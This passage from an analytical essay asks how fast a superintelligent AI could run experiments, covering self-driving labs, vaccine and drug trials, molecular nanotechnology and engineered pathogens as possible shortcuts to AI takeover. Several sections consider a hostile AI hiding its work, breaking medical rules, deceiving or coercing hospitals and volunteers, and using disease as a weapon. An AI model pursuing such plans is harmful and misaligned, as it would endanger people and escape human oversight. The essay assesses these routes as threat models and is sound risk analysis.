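An AI could also look for a faster test that gives the same answer as a slow one. Doctors have tried this, sometimes with bad results. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often came before sudden death and were much quicker to measure than deaths. In a trial that first reported in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. A superintelligence would choose its substitutes more carefully, but somebody would still have to run the slow test often enough to learn whether the two agreed.

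Researchers could also run many quick, unreliable tests at once. Random errors average out, so 100 tests can together be as precise as one good test, even if each is ten times as noisy. This requires room and machines for 100 tests, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all the tests share, such as those caused by a contaminated chemical.

Running tests in parallel can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a designer needs to find the right temperature out of 1,000 possibilities, and each test shows only whether the answer is higher or lower. Testing one temperature at a time takes ten rounds and ten tests. Running 31 tests at a time takes two rounds and up to 62 tests, and finishing in one round takes 999. Each round saved requires more extra tests than the one before. The designer must also know beforehand that temperature is what matters, since a surprising result can change the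 question and make the rest of the batch useless.

An AI that can do a lot of thinking for each experiment could also test several things at once and work out afterwards which of them caused the results. Statisticians already design experiments this way. To learn which of seven ingredients matter, a chemist can make eight mixtures, each with a different combination of them. Comparing the four mixtures that contain an ingredient with the four that don't gives its effect as precisely as 32 runs in which the chemist changed one ingredient at a time. But with only eight mixtures, the chemist cannot tell whether an effect comes from one ingredient or from two others acting together. Such joint effects are common in a living cell, where thousands of molecules affect one another.

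Better instruments could save more time than any of these. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that, instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, orders one bacterium with the genes to make them all, perhaps one that responds to radio signals so that the AI needn't wait for technicians. Developing that bacterium would itself take experiments. The bacterium could make only molecules that living cells can make, and even fast-growing bacteria take about 20 minutes to divide.

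The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, shows that people can find and remove a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers did most of the work in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. But finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen is a speed-up of only 15%. The larger gains came afterwards, when companies built machines that read DNA in a completely different way. By 2022 a team at Stanford had read a patient's genome in about five hours, thousands of times faster than the original project, but developing the instruments took almost two decades. The project had also left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repeated stretches, which other researchers finished reading only in 2022 with newer machines.

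The last suggestion is to build something that works whichever guess turns out to be right. In 2020, for example, the United States government paid companies to manufacture several COVID vaccines before anyone knew which would work. It never authorised AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's, but having several candidates saved months. The drawback was that factory capacity went to products that might never be used.

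Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers already experiment less when experiments are expensive. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and then fix it, while the builders of a space probe put great effort into getting it right before launch. But much of that effort goes into physical tests on the ground. In 2018 engineers found that screws and washers had come loose from the James Webb Space Telescope after a test that blasted it with sound, a problem they had not predicted by calculation.

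Apart from rethinking old results, most of these methods save time by using more equipment. A government or large company could afford that, but an AI in hiding would have trouble doing it, because a hundred furnaces are much harder to conceal than one.

### Amodei on biology

Amodei applies his list of limiting factors mainly to biology, where he used to work. He thinks the three that matter most are the speed of living things, the lack of good data and the complexity of the body. Experiments can take months in animals and years in humans. There is plenty of data, but much of it is ambiguous. When Amodei measured the proteins in biological samples, his measurements could fail to show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell.

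Amodei nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He claims that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks that most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams of AIs could work on them at once.

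The CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests. In the 1980s biologists had noticed only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 several groups found that the pieces between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could find this only because other scientists had by then sequenced enough viruses. Biologists then had to show by experiment that the system protects bacteria, and identify its parts. A smarter biologist might have saved many of those 25 years, but would still have needed the virus sequences and the experiments.

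Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speed-up because experiments take time and some depend on earlier ones. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, though both would be at least a hundred times the normal pace. He distinguishes them because he thinks every project has a minimum delay, set by the length of an experiment and the number of rounds it needs, while the number of projects that can run at once may be very large. Parallel projects suit medicine, where patients benefit from a hundred new drugs even if each takes several years. An AI trying to win a conflict quickly would care more about the delay, because a thousand projects that all take three years would not help it in the first month.

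A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid each of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but Amodei's estimate depends on how long it would take to find ways around them, and any new kind of laboratory has to be developed using existing laboratories.

### Laboratories that run themselves

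A self-driving laboratory uses software to choose each experiment and robots to carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common measure of performance called the acceleration factor. This is the number of experiments a reference strategy, such as choosing experiments at random, needs to reach a given goal, divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. It therefore measures how well the software chooses experiments, not how many days the work takes.

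The most famous example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Language models trained on published papers suggested recipes, and robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them in four furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. If a recipe failed, another program proposed a new one. In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. The paper originally claimed success with 41 of the 58 target compounds, which it described as novel.

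Chemists disputed the results within weeks. In 2024, Josh Leeman and colleagues reported that none of the materials were new and that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable. They also argued that the calculations had assigned each element a fixed place in the crystal, although elements often mix, and that many of the products were known mixed materials. In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 successes and called four inconclusive. They also removed one material that they had mistakenly included in the training data.

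By the corrected count, the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 target compounds, or 63%, although only 30% of its recipes worked. Of the 17 outright failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The lab held samples at high temperature for four hours, and researchers later made two of the missing compounds by regrinding the failed products by hand and heating them more strongly. The robots saved a lot of labour, but longer heating would have left time for fewer recipes in the 17-day run.

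Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that speed is a poor measure of such systems. They would separately count the experiments a laboratory attempts, the experiments that turn out to be valid, and the claims that others independently confirm. A laboratory that produces doubtful results a hundred times faster can give an AI more to check without adding to its knowledge.

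Newer laboratories have reported large gains on narrower problems. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When the laboratory chooses its next experiment* describes PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University that made tiny light-emitting crystals inside moving droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and used each result to adjust the next recipe. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a group that tested 30 catalysts in two hours and found a record-breaking one in five weeks. The twelvefold gain relies on the group's estimate that conventional work, which nobody carried out, would have taken 60 weeks.

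OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston, ran the largest test with a general-purpose AI. They wanted to make protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, designed batches of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that six rounds took six months and covered about 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

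Only about five days of the six-month project were unavoidable waiting, because there were six rounds and each batch normally had to incubate for 20 hours. If everything else had been instant, the project could have gone about 36 times as fast. In practice, staff had to reformulate liquids that the robots could not dispense accurately, buy ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and prepare better DNA and cell extract. The group left out most of the enzymes GPT-5 proposed because nobody sold them. When the laboratory was busy, some batches sat for up to 30 hours.

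A superintelligence could have foreseen some of these problems, and a larger laboratory would have had shorter queues. The last three rounds took two months, half as long as the first three. A large improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and the previous record-holders' paper, and Ginkgo switched to its better DNA and extract, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

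OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the materials. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced only six in large enough amounts to show up on a standard test. But GPT-5 made few basic mistakes, with serious errors in only two of 480 plates.

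Robots are also getting better at long sequences of delicate work. AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, stored digital data in DNA and recovered it exactly after 11,382 hardware operations (Jiang, *AI-native scientific laboratory AutoDNA makes its debut*, 2026). A machine that failed once in every 10,000 operations would probably spoil a run that long unless it could recover from its mistakes. Running several protocols at once made the work 3.2 times faster (EconoTimes, *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types*, 2026).

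These gains have not yet sped up science much overall. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the rate of materials discovery, and that predicted materials now outnumber synthesised ones by orders of magnitude. Biology has the same problem. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a Swedish system that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to test some of those involving five of the amino acids, and people still did part of the physical work. An AI with far better ideas would need to test fewer of them, but today's laboratories already have more ideas than they can test.

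### A fast vaccine and a slower drug

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID virus on 10 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within three days, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that designed it instantly would have shortened those eleven months by less than 1%.

Most of the time was spent making doses and testing them on people. The main trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, began in July. Each person had two injections 28 days apart, and the researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second. They then waited until enough volunteers had caught the virus. The first analysis, in November, covered 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group.

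Moderna took 45 days to make its first batch. Adding 28 and 14 days gives 87, or about three months. This is a rough minimum for that vaccine, assuming that the first batch had enough doses for the large trial, that the trial began as soon as the batch was ready, and that infections came quickly. Amodei thinks the authorities should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. By either estimate, caution, money and factory capacity accounted for several of the eleven months.

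Drugs usually take much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. The company reached a candidate in about 18 months, which is fast, and announced it in 2021. Four years later it published the results of a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the result was promising but still needed larger trials.

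Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Sample-size arithmetic supports this. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs roughly 16 ÷ d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation among patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 people, but if d is 1, it needs 16. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs could therefore test them on far fewer people.

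Checking a drug for rare side effects takes many patients, however effective the drug is. If 3,000 people take it and none suffers a particular harm, doctors can be about 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Some harms also take a year to appear, and a one-month trial would miss them.

### Delays that an AI could ignore

A hostile AI could break the rules that slow medical research, but it could not change the biology that also slows it. The two kinds of delay are easy to confuse because they overlap.

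| Delay in testing a vaccine or drug | Main cause | Would breaking the rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells and making the first doses | Biology and equipment | No |
| The gap between injections and the time for immunity to develop | Biology | No, though a shorter schedule might work less well |
| Waiting for volunteers to catch the disease | Mostly ethics | Yes, by infecting them deliberately |
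| Watching for late side effects | Biology, and the wish to avoid harm | Yes, if the AI accepted the harm |
| Applications, reviews and inspections | Regulation | Yes |

Researchers can sometimes legally infect volunteers, as a British team did in 2021 when it gave COVID to a small group of healthy young adults under close supervision. An AI could use the same method without permission, but it would need people to test on and somewhere to keep them. Hospitals, suppliers and volunteers cooperate with researchers largely because the researchers follow the rules. An AI that broke the rules would have to deceive or coerce these groups, and would probably have to work on a smaller scale to avoid discovery, so it would lose some of the time it had saved.

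Outside medicine, there is often much less regulation to avoid. The A-Lab's failures came mainly from slow chemical reactions. Smith and colleagues describe months of adjusting liquids, buying ingredients and improving cell extract, and mention no regulator.

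## Could advanced nanotechnology be built with little experimentation?

The machines in *AGI Ruin* would be harder to develop than a vaccine, because nobody has built anything like them. They depend on atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology that would build objects by placing molecules in chosen positions. Today, a machinist cutting steel can't choose where each atom ends up, and a chemist mixing two liquids leaves the molecules to meet at random. An AI with atomically precise factories could use them to make more factories, and would soon have little need for human suppliers. But it would have to develop the first ones in laboratories that belong to people, so it could get them quickly only if it could do most of the work by thinking.

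### Drexler's nanofactory

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that factories could build smaller factories, and so on down to the scale of atoms. The engineer K. Eric Drexler took up the idea, arguing in 1981 that anyone who could design proteins could use them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), describes "assemblers", molecular devices that could make almost anything from common raw materials, including more assemblers.

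Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes something closer to an ordinary factory. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, a mature version might fit on a desk. Tiny devices would carry simple molecules into position and press them together, and larger devices would join the resulting parts into bigger ones. A data file would specify the product, as it does for a 3D printer. Drexler is more confident in his analysis of these factories than in his analysis of free-roaming assemblers.

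According to *Nanosystems*, each device could carry out more than a million operations a second, and the factory could make a one-kilogram object, or double its own capacity, in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms. One device adding a million atoms a second would take 1.6 trillion years to make it, so finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. People could never make that many one at a time, so the proposal depends on factories that make factories.

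### The dispute with Smalley

Cells already build things one molecule at a time. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. The chain then folds up on its own. All this happens in water, where molecules drift until they bump into the right partner and the molecular machines constantly bend and shake. Drexler's factory would consist of stiff parts working in a vacuum, with strong bonds running in every direction as they do in diamond. Its conveyors and arms would bring molecules together instead of relying on them to drift into place.

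Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that controlling a reaction would take many tiny "fingers", which would be too fat to fit around the reacting atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Two years later he and Drexler debated the question in open letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

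Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while it reacts, so a machine only has to hold the whole molecule in the right place. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes need water and nothing working in water could make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler replied that his factories would use machines instead of enzymes, to bring reactive molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with.

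Smalley's claim about water was too strong. Chemists control many reactions without water, and experiments in the 1980s had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents that are almost dry. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* records that Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none willing to endorse his argument about water. Smalley's better objection was that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that work reliably might be very short. Drexler had calculations suggesting otherwise but no experiments.

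Official reviews did not settle the matter. The US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of such factories, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, although GiveWell thinks its criticism may have been aimed at the roaming assemblers.

### What living cells prove

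Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for nanotechnology in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online companion to their book. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and many kinds can copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes can make an enormous variety of proteins, and proteins can make other materials, such as bone. So self-copying molecular factories are possible.

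Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if stiffer machines would work better, nature never produced them because evolution is a poor designer. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% reproductive advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. Evolution is also bad at producing inventions that need several changes at once. If a device requires five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have them all. A rigid arm that places atoms does nothing until it is complete, so evolution would probably not produce it even if an engineer would find it easy.

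They also argue that proteins are weak. Strong covalent bonds run along a protein's chain, but much weaker forces hold the chain in its folded shape. A carbon–carbon bond has an energy of about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). They estimate that the folding forces are at least ten times weaker, and perhaps hundreds or thousands of times weaker. The random jostling of molecules at room temperature supplies around 0.004 attojoules. A single weak contact can therefore break by chance, and a protein keeps its shape only because it has many of them. The same jostling would hardly affect a diamond-like part, because covalent bonds hold it together.

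To show how far biology is from physical limits, they describe an artificial red blood cell that the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. He calculated that the cell, a tiny pressure vessel made of diamond or sapphire, would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. They expect his exact design to fail in some way, but they think some design could carry oxygen hundreds of times better than blood does.

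All this is good evidence that better machines than cells are possible, but weaker evidence about how long they would take to develop. Birds proved that flight was possible, yet inventors failed for centuries to fly. The evidence also covers only soft machines that work in water, since no organism builds itself from diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could work out the engineering mostly by thinking, and that testing would not need to take very long. They don't estimate how many tests would be needed.

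### The attempt to build with diamond

titotal reviewed the attempts to build with diamond in 2023. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started a project called the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned first to place atoms on diamond by mechanical force, then to assemble complex structures, then to run many assemblers in parallel, and finally to build a factory. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. All the publications titotal found from the project were theoretical.

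One of them shows why even the first step is hard. The plan was to hold a pair of carbon atoms on the end of a tool, press the pair onto a diamond surface, and pull the tool away. titotal compares this to a bricklayer who has to glue a brick to one hand, glue the brick to the wall, and then tear the hand free. The pair bonds easily to the surface, but pulling the tool away takes a lot of energy, and it takes less if the pair comes with the tool than if it stays behind. In the simulation, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. In a later paper's more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool always worked, but titotal doubted that result.

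Only one team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried the experiments. It spent ten months on diamond, starting in 2008, and got a few blurred images. Moriarty told titotal that the main trouble was the microscope's tip. Researchers working on silicon can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, but on diamond they have to take it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. A clean, flat surface is also much harder to prepare on diamond than on silicon. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped pairs of atoms back and forth using mechanical force. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

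The problem with the tip made the simulated tools useless in practice, and a theorist could easily have missed it. A superintelligence might have foreseen it, or chosen silicon from the start, but titotal argues that it would still have faced a great many other practical problems.

### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

titotal called this line of research fairly dead, while allowing that somebody might revive it. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since done so on silicon, with Freitas and Merkle among its researchers. It uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them. CBN reversed the arrangement. Its researchers scatter tall molecules over a surface and move a flat piece of silicon above them, so that each molecule acts as a fixed tip.

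Each molecule is a small diamond-like cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top holding a pair of carbon atoms. An iodine atom caps the pair until the researchers remove the iodine with a voltage. They then turn the voltage off and lower the silicon until the carbon bonds to it. When they pull the silicon back, a bond has to break. It is hard to predict which one, because the calculated strengths of the carbon's bonds to the germanium and to the silicon are within 1% of each other.

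In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried to use a molecule to place pairs of carbon atoms on bare silicon. The molecule left its carbon pair behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and it often tore out a silicon atom instead. Because of such failures, the group could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. They then replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon, expecting carbon's stronger bond to favour tearing silicon out, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

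*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from preparing the surface. The researchers coated the silicon with hydrogen, which stops it reacting, and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. The first pair of carbon atoms landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and a second pair beside it in 71 of 73. They then added another pair to each, making two chains of four atoms, and succeeded in 45 of 49 attempts with the first chain and 27 of 32 with the second. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

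These experiments partly answer Smalley's objection. Simple mechanical motion can produce the intended reaction reliably, in a vacuum and without an enzyme, if chemists choose the right tool and surface. His guess that the list of reliable reactions is short may still be right, since CBN has shown only a few.

They also show how much remains to be done. One of Drexler's designs is a gear of about 3,500 atoms. Building it from carbon pairs would take 1,750 steps, and for an even chance of making no mistakes, each step could fail only about once in 2,500 tries. The best step that Cowie and colleagues report failed about once in 36. Steps could fail more often if mistakes were found and repaired along the way, and Blue and colleagues have already removed stray silicon atoms this way. But the carbon structures lie on the surface of a silicon crystal at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. Chemists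 make the tool molecules by ordinary methods, and each molecule donates its carbon only once. Both reports are the company's own preprints, and the researchers identified the structures largely by comparing microscope images with simulations.

### Machines that have to live outdoors

Critics also doubt that tiny machines could survive and copy themselves outside a laboratory. Surfaces stick together strongly at that scale, so loose parts would clump unless water separated them. Placing carbon on diamond requires molecules so reactive that they must be kept in a vacuum, and a microscopic machine could not let raw materials in without letting gas in too. A machine with a diamond shell would also have trouble dividing, since nothing removes carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature. If the machine used enzymes to make its fuel and raw materials, it would need water and ribosomes, which would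 make it a living cell that had no need for robot arms.

Defenders have replies to most of these points. Parts can't clump if strong bonds fix them in place, and a shell could consist of panels that unfold when the machine divides. Creating the vacuum would also take little energy. Pushing the air out of a cubic micrometre takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly what a cell gets from a million molecules of its fuel, ATP, and a bacterium uses billions of those to copy itself. The main question is how fast the air would leak back in. *Nanosystems* includes a design for a molecular pump, but nobody has built one, and critics say that a shell made of panels would not be airtight.

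These objections apply much less to a desktop factory, where ordinary equipment could supply the vacuum and purified chemicals. Such a factory would be very useful to an AI, but it would need electricity, supplies and space. The machines in *AGI Ruin* would have only sunlight and air to run on as they spread across the world. An argument that desktop factories are feasible therefore doesn't show that this scenario is feasible.

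### Designing parts that nobody has tested

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that no mind could build nanomachines without experiments. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time, but only because manufacturers have tested every chip on it. No comparable catalogue of tested parts exists for nanomachines. An AI also could not easily hide the necessary tests inside other work, because it would learn little about how these parts behave from experiments on unrelated things.

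Yudkowsky replied that people once made the same objection about protein folding. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could find some proteins that fold predictably, and AlphaFold 2 went much further. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large archive of measured protein structures, and no similar archive exists for rigid nanomachines.

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler observes that engineers measure the strength of a grade of steel once, by pulling a sample until it breaks, and then use the result to design any number of bridges. An AI could do the same with a few molecular parts. It would need far fewer tests than if it had to try every machine, but it would still have to make and measure those parts.

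The CBN results give a rough idea of how well theory works so far. Theory correctly suggested that changing one atom would produce a better tool for removing silicon. Simulations also predicted the four-carbon chain, which no one had reported before. But they could not predict how often the original tool would leave its carbon behind, which the researchers learned by trying it 197 times.

### Drexler's route through proteins

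Drexler recommends working in stages rather than starting with diamond. In his letters to Smalley, he described how researchers would first build machines from molecules that assemble themselves in water, then use those machines to gain some control over chemical reactions, and then use that control to make better machines. One early stage, which he described to GiveWell, is a 3D printer made of biological molecules. It would float in liquid and move in steps of about a nanometre, roughly ten times too coarse to position small molecules.

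In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, from his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler says that protein design held up this plan for about 40 years and that AI has now removed the obstacle. He still describes the chain of required developments as "long", running from engineering whole systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck, with AI setting the pace. He has also launched an open-source program for designing molecular machines. *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, an account by someone who attended the launch, suggests that venture capitalists would want to see at least an outline of a path to commercial nanotechnology by the early 2030s.

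The physicist Richard Jones, whom GiveWell interviewed, agrees that biological materials are the more promising starting point but doubts that soft machines could build hard ones. That step, from soft machines to hard ones, has the least evidence. Cells do make hard materials such as bone, but they create the conditions in which minerals form rather than putting each atom in a chosen place.

### Epoch AI's method applied to nanotechnology

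Epoch AI proposes defining a technology, stating what the AIs can do, and then estimating how long development would take. The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to look for a plausible path to a future technology, as Drexler did in *Nanosystems*. Epoch AI wants the same work done with explicit assumptions about AI, but its writers could think of only one public example, which is about solar power.

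For nanotechnology, the target might be a factory with rigid molecular parts that can make a complete copy of itself from supplied chemicals. Suppose there are a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts and running a hundred times as fast, and that they can use existing laboratories. The work would then have roughly these stages:

| Stage | Evidence for rigid machines | Do cells do it? |
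|---|---|---|
| Place a chosen molecule in a chosen spot | Yes, on silicon near absolute zero, with 84–97% success | Yes |
| Build a solid part from thousands of atoms | No; Cowie and colleagues reached 18 carbon atoms, spread over a surface | Yes, from protein |
| Join parts into a machine that moves | Designs and simulations only | Yes |
| Reload the tools so that they can work again | Designs only; the CBN molecules donate once | Yes |
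| Run vast numbers of machines together | Calculations only | Yes |
| Copy the whole factory | Calculations only | Yes |

A factory that had to operate outdoors would need a further stage, with even less evidence behind it.

The billion AIs would do the design work for every stage almost at once. They could also prepare for many possible results, and try silicon, diamond and proteins in parallel. But they couldn't test a moving machine before somebody had made its parts, so the physical work would go mostly in sequence. The time it took would depend on how many rounds of testing each stage needed and how long each round lasted, and we can't get either number from past research. Eighteen years passed between Nottingham's first experiments and CBN's results, but few people were working on the problem for much of that time, and CBN used a different method.

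Assumptions about laboratories matter as much as assumptions about the AIs. CBN's researchers lowered the silicon by 50 trillionths of a metre at a time and took an image after each step, so an AI that thought faster but used the same method would still have to wait for the microscope.

### Published guesses

The early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. Twenty years after his 1995 forecast, Drexler told GiveWell that a dangerous or transformative form might be possible within a decade, with a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, said the same. Moriarty, Jones and the biotechnologist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer.

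titotal guessed in 2023 that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. This was a judgement based on the slow progress with diamond. It predates CBN's results on silicon, which ought to shorten the estimate somewhat, and it did not allow for superintelligence.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50% and of a diamond-like one at about 5%, but called both numbers wild guesses. titotal put the chance of diamond-like factories between 0 and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria was physically possible. These estimates partly measure different things, since a machine can be physically possible and still take a century to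 develop.

The commenter also suggested a more systematic method. Nobody knows how much more research nanotechnology needs, so one could give each tenfold increase in effort, say, a 5% chance of being enough if the previous increases were not. A millionfold increase is six such steps, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With a 10% chance per step, the probability would be 47%. This makes the guess explicit, but it works only if "effort" measures whatever is in short supply. A million superintelligences might do a million times as much thinking but only ten times as many experiments. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. The commenter was unsure whether it would be experiments or computing power, but did not expect a shortage of ideas.

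Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, although their argument doesn't depend on it. Drexler regards nanotechnology as secondary, because AI would bring advances in robotics, production and automated research that lead to similar results. GiveWell's interviewees also thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous progress, unless it came from a secret effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. An AI trying to develop nanotechnology unnoticed would have to run such an effort, probably with human staff and laboratories.

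## Could engineered pathogens give an AI a shortcut to power?

Pathogens probably give people who expect a fast takeover their strongest case. A pathogen, meaning a virus or microbe that causes illness, multiplies inside the people it infects, so an AI that used one as a weapon would need no factory to make it in bulk and no army to carry it around the world. Because pathogens already copy themselves, which no diamond-like machine built so far can do, the case does not rest on any disputed claim about what physics allows.

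Disease shortens the building and deployment steps of conversion more than any other route, because infections multiply without anyone having to manufacture anything. If one infection kept doubling, 33 doublings would produce more infections than there are people alive. Real epidemics slow down long before that, because people gain immunity, die or avoid one another.

Destroying things also takes less precision than building them. Vaccine developers have to show that their product protects most people and harms almost nobody, while someone who only wants to do harm can accept failures that would end any medical project. The defenders would need a treatment or vaccine, which could take most of a year, as it did with COVID.

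However, a pathogen can copy itself only after somebody has made one that does what the plan requires. That takes skilled laboratory work, and the governments and terrorist groups that tried to make biological weapons found it very hard.

### Programmes that fell short

Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that about two dozen countries have organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Cross and Carus know of only two countries, the Soviet Union and the United States, that became able to spread biological agents on a large scale.

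Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from those two programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she says that even these two had rather limited success, and that terrorist groups have usually failed completely. She thinks the main obstacle was acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Veterans of the American programme told her it took them about two decades to feel that they knew enough. At one Soviet laboratory, leading specialists in the relevant field spent five years learning weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them.

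In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a weapon that Soviet scientists designed in Russia and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. Even with samples and detailed protocols, the plant's staff could not make the weapon until a team from the original institute came to work beside them. Reaching production took five years, including three years of experiments to adapt the process to the plant's equipment and conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

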